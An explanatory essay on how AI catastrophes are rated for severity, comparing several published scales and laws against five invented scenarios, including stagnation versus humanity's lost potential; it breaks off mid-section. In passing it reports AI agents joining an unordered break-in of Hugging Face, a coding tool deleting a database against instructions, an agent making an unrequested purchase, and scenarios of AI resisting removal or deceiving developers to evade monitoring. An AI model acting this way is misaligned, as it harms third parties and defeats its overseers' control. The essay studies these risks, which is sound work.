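# Rating the severity of AI catastrophes, and how a mediocre future compares with the best achievable one

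## What a severity rating measures

A severity rating is a number or label for how bad an event would be if it happened. Safety engineers rate fuel leaks and brake failures this way, and governments rate pandemics and cyberattacks. Researchers now also rate the possible effects of artificial intelligence, from a software fault that cuts power to a region to human extinction.

Most severity scales for AI measure harm relative to the present world, such as deaths, financial losses and lost rights. A smaller group rates an event by the estimated share of humanity's possible future it would destroy. The two approaches differ most in how they rate futures in which everyone survives, perhaps in comfort, but humanity achieves far less than it could have.

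Five invented scenarios can serve as test cases for both kinds of scale. None is a forecast.

1. A power failure: an AI system causes a blackout in which 200 people die, with losses of $30 billion.
2. A pandemic: with help from AI, someone starts an outbreak that kills 50 million people and costs $20 trillion. The world then recovers fully.
3. Permanent stagnation: ten billion people live at the standard of today's rich countries, and no further progress ever happens.
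4. Permanent inequality: the world is rich and nobody is poor, but a few thousand people hold nearly all resources and power, for good.
5. Extinction.

### Severity, probability and risk

A severity rating measures how bad the consequences of an event would be, regardless of how likely the event is. Everyday speech often blurs severity and likelihood, so a "serious risk" can mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. Regulators distinguish them. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that this older definition also appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards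 are based. It also cites a 1981 scheme by Kaplan and Garrick that describes a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

Suppose the power failure has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year and the pandemic has a one-in-2.5-million chance. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 200 × 1/10 = 20 expected deaths per year for the power failure and 50,000,000 × 1/2,500,000 = 20 for the pandemic. The two risks are equal by this measure, but the pandemic is still 250,000 times as severe.

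Each of those 20s is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the general form as the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all possible events E, where P is probability and s is severity. In the paper's example, an outcome scored −1,000 has a 30 percent chance and an outcome scored 0 has a 70 percent chance. The expected value is −300, which matches neither possible outcome.

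One reason to state severity separately from probability is that a regulator who looked only at their product could classify an appalling but unlikely harm as "minimal risk". Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act avoids this by considering severity first. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions), because of their effect on people's rights, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case.

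Probability is also the harder of the two numbers to define, partly because it depends on what counts as the event. If each conversation with a chatbot has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, any single conversation looks safe, but at least one harm is almost certain over ten million conversations. Events that have never happened, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, also have no past frequency to measure. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a statistician who relies only on observed frequencies may put the probability of such an event at zero, while one who starts from a prior estimate will put it above zero. A company that prefers an estimate of zero has an incentive to collect as little data as possible, a practice they call "risk hacking".

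Severity is hard to measure, mostly because different harms have no common unit. Lost rights are harder to count than deaths or dollars. A court can put a monetary figure on a violated right, as EU judges did when they awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Few people would want to value the end of democracy that way, and the Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. When harms have no common unit, people tend to rank them instead.

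### What kind of number it is

A ranking contains less information than its numerals appear to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the operations that make sense on them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies that classification to risk ratings.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. School grades are ordinal, and so are finishing positions in a race, which don't show whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, the distances between values are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing being measured, so ratios are meaningful too. Weight and death tolls are both measured on ratio scales, so 400 deaths are twice as many as 200.

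Logarithmic scales need more care, because equal steps stand for equal multiplications. In powers of ten, the levels might be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Such scales are useful when outcomes differ enormously. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the death tolls puts the power failure at 2.3, the pandemic at 7.7 and extinction, with about eight billion people alive today, at 9.9. The gap between the pandemic and extinction then looks modest, at 2.2 steps, although it is nearly eight billion lives. Averages change as well, and which one is appropriate depends on the question. The midpoint between 2.3 and 7.7 is 5, or 100,000 deaths, while the ordinary average of 200 and 50 million is just over 25 million.

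Ratings on an ordinal scale may have no legitimate average. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out six levels of harm, with the September 11 attacks as an example of level 3 and the Second World War as an example of level 5. The upper limit on deaths at each level comes from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. Before rounding, the limits for levels 1 to 5 are 21, 714, 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. If one AI system causes two accidents at level 3, and another causes one at level 1 and one at level 5, the average level is 3 for both. But the first system's accidents together kill at most 78,540 people, while the second's kill at least about 3.5 million, more than forty times as many.

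Changing the numerals would not fix this if order is all the scale contains, because any numerals that preserve the order are then equally legitimate. Krisper lists 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 as another way to number five levels. With those numerals, A averages 4 and B averages 8.5, so B comes out worse, as it should. But 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 preserves the same order and gives A an average of 10 and B only 6.5. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives Stevens's principle, which is to use only statistics that stay the same when one switches between equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers. The median of a long list of ratings meets this requirement because the middle item remains the middle item, but the mean does not. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens as writing that, to average in the usual sense, "we need to begin with more than an ordinal assignment ...".

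In the Fibonacci case, an analyst can go back to the death tolls behind the levels, but severity ratings often have no such figures behind them. In June 2026, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database of harms involving AI, had severity ratings from 0 to 5 for 1,498 incidents across ten kinds of harm, including harm to privacy and democracy. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, caution that these labels rank severity but don't justify treating neighbouring levels as equally far apart. They instead use the number of incidents at each level. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5, and these counts are more informative than any average.

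Multiplying ratings causes the same kind of trouble. Many organisations do this, or something close to it, when they use a risk matrix, a grid that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Krisper repeats an example in which one source leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small leak's severity is rated negligible, so it ends up with a medium score while the large leak gets a high one. Over a week, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the large one.

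Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than a tenth, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can do worse than guessing when the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones, as is presumably the case for AI disasters.

The top of a severity scale matters most for catastrophes, and ordinal scales tend to group very different outcomes there. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, uses five levels. For physical harm, the highest level covers anything above one million deaths as well as an existential threat to humanity. A pandemic that kills more than one million people and human extinction would both score 5, so a rater who thinks extinction is far worse cannot give it a higher score.

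### Two baselines for a loss

Losses are measured against a baseline, which so far has been the world as it is today. Laws generally use the same baseline. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a person's death or serious injury to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. An investigator can check for each of these after the event, and the power failure clearly meets the definition.

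The other baseline is the future humanity could have had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses this baseline to distinguish catastrophes that allow eventual recovery from existential ones, which either end humanity or permanently prevent it from achieving what it otherwise might have. Nobody can observe that future, so measuring against it requires guesses about what was possible and a moral view about what would have made it good.

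The main reason to accept such a speculative yardstick is an expected-value argument, whose best-known defenders include the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. If humanity lasts another million years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, there will be 100 trillion future lives, compared with about eight billion people alive now. Even if this future has only a 1 percent chance, and every other possibility counts as zero, the expected number of future lives is one trillion, or 125 times the present population. If future lives matter as much as present ones, most of what humanity stands to lose is in the future.

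The multiplication is hard to fault, so critics dispute its inputs. Some deny that people who never come to exist lose anything. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to people alive at the time. Others distrust any method that lets a vast number multiplied by a guessed probability outweigh harms that people can see and measure. A long future also might not be a good one. Grey and Segerie describe possible futures containing far more suffering than exists today, and prolonging such a future would make things worse. The argument therefore needs a premise about the quality of the future as well as its length.

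The choice of baseline changes how the five scenarios look.

| Scenario | Measured from today | Measured from the future humanity could have had |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power failure | 200 deaths, $30 billion | Almost no loss |
| 2. Pandemic, then full recovery | 50 million deaths, $20 trillion | Almost no loss |
| 3. Permanent stagnation | No deaths; most people better off than now | Possibly a very large loss |
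| 4. Permanent inequality | Few or no deaths, no poverty; nearly everyone without power | Possibly a very large loss |
| 5. Extinction | About eight billion deaths | Everything |

Stagnation is the clearest case. No one dies of it, and a scale that starts from the present would count it as an enormous improvement, since most people today live well below rich-country standards. Even the sum about future lives would show no loss, because it assumes the same population, ten billion people at a time. Stagnation counts as a loss only if the future could have held much better lives, or many more of them.

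The unequal world is harder to rate because its score depends on whether the rater counts political harms. The five-level scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists "authoritarian lock-in" at its highest level under democratic norms. A rater who considered scenario 4 a case of authoritarian lock-in would give it a 5, the same score as extinction, while one who looked only at the columns for physical harm and financial loss would record no harm.

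The future baseline has a flaw too, because it understates the severity of the pandemic in Scenario 2. The 50 million deaths would make it one of the deadliest events in history, but they are only one in two million of the 100 trillion possible lives. A scale that measured only the share of the future lost would round that to zero.

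## Scales that count deaths, money and other present harm

A scale that measures harm from the present can easily register 50 million deaths. It is harder to decide where one level ends and the next begins, and how much lost money or how many lost jobs should rank with a given number of deaths. Two published AI scales handle this differently. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* bases its Harm Severity Levels on deaths and converts other harms to match. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates ten kinds of harm separately and does not convert between them.

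### Levels built on death tolls

The six Harm Severity Levels are marginal but non-trivial (starting at 1 death), tragic (20), severe (700), devastating (40,000), extreme (3.5 million) and globally catastrophic (500 million). Someone assessing an AI system describes a way it could cause harm, estimates the deaths, financial losses and other effects, and looks up the level for each in a table. The table also lists events for comparison, such as a bad multi-car crash at level 1, a plane crash at level 2 and Hurricane Katrina at level 3.

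In the Fibonacci sequence behind these thresholds, each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on). Level 1 ends at the eighth number, 21. Multiplying by the ninth, 34, gives the end of level 2, and multiplying that by the tenth, 55, gives the end of level 3. If F(k) is the kth Fibonacci number, then:

upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

The multiplier from the top of one level to the top of the next grows at every step, from 34 between levels 1 and 2 to 144 between levels 4 and 5. The same formula would put the top of level 6 at about 117 billion deaths, nearly fifteen times the number of people alive, so in practice level 6 has no upper limit.

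The paper's reason for this accelerating progression is that harm from AI can cascade through society, from a local accident to a threat to civilisation. That is a good reason to cover a huge range, but it doesn't explain the choice of Fibonacci numbers, and the scale's designers chose the starting point partly to get practical levels. Levels that each cover a factor of ten would be easier to remember, but the scale would need ten of them to cover everything from one death to eight billion. Using only six levels makes the scale coarse at the top, where a disaster that kills four million people and one that kills 400 million are both at level 5.

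The designers then converted the death tolls into other kinds of harm. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the money threshold is $10 million per death, so level 3 begins at either 700 deaths or $7 billion. One death usually equates to about 300 people out of work for a year or more. At these rates, one lost job is equivalent to roughly $33,000.

The published table breaks these patterns in three places. Level 4 should begin at $400 billion but begins at $40 billion. This looks like a missing zero, because the level's job figure, 12 million, fits 40,000 deaths exactly. Level 5 should begin at about a billion lost jobs, but the table has 15,000, which is fewer than at level 3. Level 6 begins at $400 trillion, although $10 million per death would give $5 quadrillion. This may be deliberate, since $5 quadrillion is far more than all the wealth in the world.

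The power failure is rated level 3 because its 200 deaths are at level 2, its $30 billion in losses are at level 3, and assessors record the highest level. Adding the harms together would give the same rating. At $10 million per death, the 200 deaths come to $2 billion, and the total of $32 billion is still at level 3.

The pandemic's rating is less stable. Its 50 million deaths are at level 5 and its $20 trillion cost is at level 4, so it gets a 5 under the highest-level rule. But if someone adds up the harms instead, counting each death as $10 million, the total is $520 trillion. That is above the printed threshold for level 6, the same level as extinction, but only because the table's exchange rate changes at the top. If the table used $10 million per death throughout, the total would be well within level 5.

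Extinction is at level 6 by any method, as is every disaster that kills more than 500 million people. Stagnation has no place in the table, because nobody dies or loses anything they already have. The unequal world could get almost any rating. The examples of economic damage at level 6 include "near-total value capture by AI", and one rater might decide that a few thousand people capturing nearly everything is just as bad. Another might find no harm to rate, because nobody is poor.

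### Ten kinds of harm, rated separately

The Incident Tracker's scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), although the data that Giudici and colleagues used also contained zeros. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the rating method. A language model, Claude Sonnet, reads the reports on each case in the public AI Incident Database and lists the harms. It then rates their severity in a separate step that leaves out commentary from the original reports, which had contributed to wrong ratings.

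The ten categories cover injury and death, financial loss, toxic content, discrimination, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, and harm to rights, democracy and privacy. They come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds measurable criteria to that taxonomy to make the ratings more objective.

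MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published a full set of anchors, the descriptions that fix what each level means, for a survey of experts. Four of the ten categories look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | Minor violations at most |
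| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Authoritarian takeover |
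| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

In the financial column, level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion, so a loss between those two figures, such as the power failure's $30 billion, has no level. The column for property damage has the same gap.

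Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range and begin where the previous level ends, which suggests that level 5 was meant to begin at $10 billion. That would give the power failure a 5 for financial loss, the same score as extinction. Extending level 4 to $100 billion instead would give it a 4, matching its score for deaths. Until someone fixes the table, two careful raters could disagree about whether a blackout with 200 deaths is severe or catastrophic.

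Mylius reports that in spot checks, about 20 percent of incidents had an automated severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These errors were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. They matter because a single point on the financial scale can be the difference between a loss of $1 million and one of $100 million.

Mylius also cautions, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories." If equal levels were equally bad, the anchors would imply that election interference is as bad as losing $10,000. They would also give inconsistent values for a death within level 4: about $1 million at the bottom of the level, which pairs 100 deaths with $100 million, and $10,000 at the top, which pairs a million deaths with $10 billion.

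The pandemic and extinction still both score 5 for physical harm, although extinction would kill about 160 times as many people. A top level this broad makes sense for a tool meant to sort real incidents, most of which are small. The scale has two levels for events that kill nobody, whereas the Harm Severity Levels mostly begin with a death or $10 million in damage. The broad top level becomes a problem when people use the scale to compare catastrophes that haven't happened.

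| Scenario | Harm Severity Levels (1 to 6) | Incident Tracker scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power failure | 2 for deaths, 3 for money | 4 for deaths, no level for money |
| 2. Pandemic, then full recovery | 5 for deaths, 4 for money | 5 for both |
| 3. Permanent stagnation | No level | 1 in every category |
| 4. Permanent inequality | Anything from no level to 6 | 1 for physical harm and financial loss, up to 5 for democratic norms |
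| 5. Extinction | 6 | 5 |

The power failure ranks near the bottom of one scale and near the top of the other, so anyone who hears that an AI accident was "a level 3" or "a level 4" needs to know which scale the speaker means.

### Events that do little damage

Both scales rate the harm an event causes. For decades, the nuclear industry has used a scale that also rates how close an event came to causing harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes it as a tool for telling the public how significant an event is for safety. An IAEA leaflet, *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, divides the scale's seven levels into incidents (1 to 3) and accidents (4 to 7), from an "anomaly" at level 1 to a "major accident" at level 7.

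INES is meant to be logarithmic, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's energy, but officials have to use judgement to rate a nuclear event, often long afterwards, so they can't confirm the factor of ten by measurement.

Raters using the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation inside a facility, and "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that should stop a fault from becoming an accident. An event in which a safeguard didn't work as intended can therefore get a rating even if no radiation escapes. Weakened safeguards alone can raise an event's rating to level 3, a "serious incident", at most.

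An incident in July 2026 shows what such a rating could add. During a test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also found agents that joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

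The counted harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models but was still checking whether customer data had been affected. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products. On these facts, the break-in would score 1 or perhaps 2 for privacy on the Tracker's scale. It would get a Harm Severity Level only if the clean-up cost more than $10 million.

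Few people treated the Hugging Face hack as negligible. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026), and Axios argued that hospitals, banks and utilities could be at greater risk if defenders ignored it (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which no person had ordered. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the agents' access to Hugging Face's systems had ended. A similar failure of control could have killed people if the agents had attacked a hospital network.

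*Name it to tame it*, a summary of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes AI incidents, which lead to actual harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. By these definitions, the Hugging Face break-in was a minor incident, but it also exposed a major hazard.

INES rates harm and near misses with one number, which is useful for public communication but confuses severity with risk. A level 3 may mean that people received harmful doses of radiation or that the last working safeguard prevented harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. One criterion rates harm that has occurred on a 1-to-5 scale like the Tracker's, while another covers near misses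 that reveal a weakness other systems share. In one case, researchers found that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had exposed a database containing about 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was rated 2 or 3 but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. The severity rating alone would not have flagged the case, but the near-miss criterion did.

Potential harm is hard to rate because raters have to judge how much worse things could have gone, and they can imagine almost any software fault ending in disaster. INES limits this problem by allowing weakened safeguards to raise an event's rating no higher than level 3, but neither AI scale has a comparable rule.

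### Thresholds in law

California and New York have written severity thresholds for AI into law. California's SB 53 sets them at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues based on the law as of April 2026. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same two numbers. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

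New York uses these numbers to define a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

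The power failure, with 200 deaths and $30 billion in losses, is well above the human threshold, and it is above the financial one if enough of the losses are property damage. Whether it counts also depends on the cause. It counts if a frontier model escaped its developer's control and shut down the grid, but the same harm wouldn't count if an ordinary forecasting program caused it by mistake.

These scales set very different thresholds for "catastrophic". In New York, the term applies once 51 people are killed or seriously injured. On the Tracker's scale it begins above one million deaths, and on the Harm Severity Levels "globally catastrophic" begins at 500 million. The legal threshold is low because a law that imposed duties on AI companies only after a million deaths would be of little use. A legislature also doesn't need to distinguish a pandemic from extinction, since both far exceed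 the threshold.

A threshold can be too high for other purposes. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither of SB 53's thresholds. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology failures in finance and sets several smaller thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in financial impact. The Act also requires firms to add together incidents with the same root cause, whereas SB 53's thresholds apply to each incident separately.

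Both states also require companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve death, injury or other harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the fourth requires no actual harm. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An event like the Hugging Face break-in could therefore be reportable only as deception, however serious a warning it was.

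Reporting deadlines under the EU's AI Act put harms in yet another order. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. The deadlines presumably reflect how urgently other people need to know rather than severity, so the shorter deadline for infrastructure doesn't imply that a broken power grid is worse than a death.

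### Comparing unlike harms

A common objection to severity scales is that they force people to compare things that have nothing in common. Level 4 of the Harm Severity Levels, for example, includes the Iraq War, Brexit and a tariff law like America's Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Two people could agree on every fact about these events and still disagree about whether they belong at the same level.

The Tracker keeps the categories separate, which only postpones the problem of comparing them. An official who has time to investigate five incidents out of a hundred still has to choose between a leak of medical records and a discriminatory hiring system. MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible. This rule ranks a 5 for financial loss above a 4 for deaths, which is the kind of comparison Mylius declined to make.

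Separate categories can also hide harm that is spread across several of them, because if the overall rating is the highest level in any category, five 3s rate no higher than one. Gomez and colleagues tested a case in which people used Grok, an AI chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. They judged that a single image might rate 2 or 3 and that the pattern across millions of images was a 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the case scored 3 in several categories and did not reach 4 in any, partly because distress and loss of dignity have no category of their own.

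In their impact statement, Gomez and colleagues mostly concede the objection about unlike harms. They accept that putting loss of life, psychological distress and damage to democracy on a shared scale treats them as comparable, and they don't claim that the comparison is neutral. The thresholds determine which harms get official attention. Deaths and property damage are easy to count, so they tend to get more of it than harms that are diffuse, build up slowly or fall mostly on marginalised groups. As a partial correction, they suggest raising the rating when the victims are especially vulnerable, for example when a fake sexual image is of a child. They offer the framework to aid deliberation by people with the authority to decide, not to replace it.

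This reply is honest, but it leaves open why anyone should use a shared scale. The better argument is that officials will rank unlike harms with or without a scale, and a written exchange rate at least gives critics a specific figure to dispute. Anyone who thinks $10 million per death is too low can double it and see which ratings change. This works for money and jobs, but neither scale has a rate for rights or democracy, so a rater who puts a stolen election on the same level as 40,000 deaths can defend the choice only by appealing to judgement.

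## Scales that add permanence

Neither of the two AI harm scales has a separate rating for how long a harm lasts or whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a city's water for two weeks and a leak exposes ten million people's genetic data, each costing $5 billion. The Harm Severity Levels put both at level 2 for financial cost, even though engineers can restore the water supply and nobody can make the genetic data secret again.

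Permanence makes a harm worse partly because it rules out repair and compensation. For that reason, *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) treats irreversibility as a separate property and ranks eleven kinds of harm by it. Environmental harm comes first, because species can go extinct and ecosystems can collapse. Legal and political harm comes eighth, because a court ruling or a public apology can partly undo it. Permanence can also prevent learning. Investigators study plane crashes to make later planes safer but, as Grey and Segerie point out, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards.

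Duration, persistence and irreversibility are easy to confuse. Duration is how long a harm lasts, persistence is how hard it is to stop once it has begun, and a harm is irreversible if nobody can repair the damage afterwards. A bomb that destroys a medieval library explodes in an instant and leaves nothing to stop, but the loss is permanent. A computer worm might spread for a year despite every attempt to stop it, yet do only damage that engineers can later repair in full.

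### Counting generations

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would be affected). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives six categories. Personal risks include car theft (endurable) and a fatal car crash (terminal). Local risks include a recession in one country (endurable) and genocide (terminal). Thinning of the ozone layer is a global, endurable risk. Risks that are both global and terminal are existential risks.

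This grid has no axis for time. Bostrom's later version includes time by extending the scope axis to future people. A harm can be trans-generational, affecting several generations, or pan-generational, affecting all or nearly all of them. Its severity levels are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An existential catastrophe is both pan-generational and crushing.

Measuring duration by the number of people harmed avoids the need for a separate unit of time. A harm to ten billion people in each of 100 generations is a harm to a trillion people. But the grid has no obvious place for a harm that affects a small group in every generation, such as an inherited disease. It also doesn't show why a harm lasts. A bad law that every generation chooses to keep and a regime that no generation can remove could both be pan-generational.

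This grid does have a place for stagnation and permanent inequality, because both affect every future generation. Their severity is still disputable because it depends on the baseline. Stagnation is endurable at worst compared with today, but possibly crushing compared with the future people could have had.

### Colours for the chance of extinction

Bostrom's grid does not include probability, which has to be judged separately. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) proposes a scale based mainly on probability. It is modelled on the Torino scale, which is used to inform the public how dangerous an asteroid is. Its six colours correspond to the chance of human extinction within 100 years and to the amount of effort that prevention would justify.

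| Colour | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Example | Matching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major public programmes |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
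| Red | 10% to 100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing, population control, heavy regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A larger Cuban missile crisis | Extreme war footing |

The colours rate risk more than severity. The Sun will almost certainly become a red giant and end all life on Earth, but this is rated white because it is so far in the future. A sudden 10 percent shortfall in the world's food is rated orange, although most people would survive it.

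Turchin and Denkenberger use wide bands because they think precise probabilities for such events are misleading, and because the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. They say, for example, that an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of impact would call for nearly the same effort as one with a 25 percent chance. But in their own table, a 5 percent chance of extinction is orange and a 25 percent chance is red, and the two colors call for very different levels of action.

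Experts can also adjust a colour for other features of a risk, or choose one when nobody knows the probability. The rating for AI seems to depend on this flexibility. A second table, which adds the size of the catastrophe, gives AI that doesn't share human goals a 1 to 10 percent chance. At that probability, human extinction would be orange, but the table lists AI under the destruction of all life on Earth, which Turchin and Denkenberger consider worse. A red rating could therefore mean a very high chance of extinction, a lower chance of a larger catastrophe, or that experts agree the problem is urgent.

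The scale takes extinction as its reference point because its designers consider lost human potential too hard to define or measure. Smaller disasters matter partly because they might lead to larger ones. The designers put the chance of eventual extinction at at least 1 percent for any catastrophe that kills a billion people, and the chance that a collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe at 10 percent. An earlier forum post, *Levels of global catastrophes*, argues for connecting small disasters to large ones on practical grounds, because policymakers can work with an extreme case of a risk they already manage but not with a risk described as infinitely important.

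Those percentages are guesses, and high by some standards. The same paper cites the climate scientist Luke Oman's estimate that a severe nuclear winter would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, which is at least a hundred times lower than the 1 percent minimum. Part of the difference may be that Turchin and Denkenberger include chains of later disasters, such as a weakened society failing to survive the next shock.

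A seven-level scale of "apocalypses" posted on an internet forum, by contrast, grades only permanent damage and ignores probability. A war that kills 100 million people is at level 0 if the world can rebuild. Levels 1 to 3 cover lasting losses of the world economy, contact between continents, and knowledge. Extinction is at level 4, and the levels above it cover the end of all life on Earth, the galaxy and the universe. The scale clearly separates the pandemic from extinction, but it puts the pandemic's 50 million deaths at level 0, the same as the power failure.

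The forum scale has no level for stagnation, because stagnation doesn't destroy anything. One reader noticed this kind of gap and suggested adding an apocalypse in which humans exist almost forever but nothing new ever happens.

### A score for loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to rate severity and persistence together. Loss of control roughly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The researchers searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that explain in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost.

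Four of the 12 disasters end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve failures of critical infrastructure, and one each involves war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The researchers found a published estimate for the same or a similar disaster in about half of the 12 cases, and made their own rough calculations for the rest.

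Stix and colleagues define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to stop the process it has already started. In an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, switching off the system might be easy, but the virus would continue to spread.

One taxonomy of AI loss of control divides events into three classes. A Deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. Examples include an AI coding tool that deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually do so. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing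 hospitals and ports. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues took the line between Deviation and Bounded from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the attack caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, but Stix and colleagues chose the highest one. They found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature, so the line between Bounded and Strict on their graph is only illustrative.

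Each event's position on the graph comes from its estimated cost:

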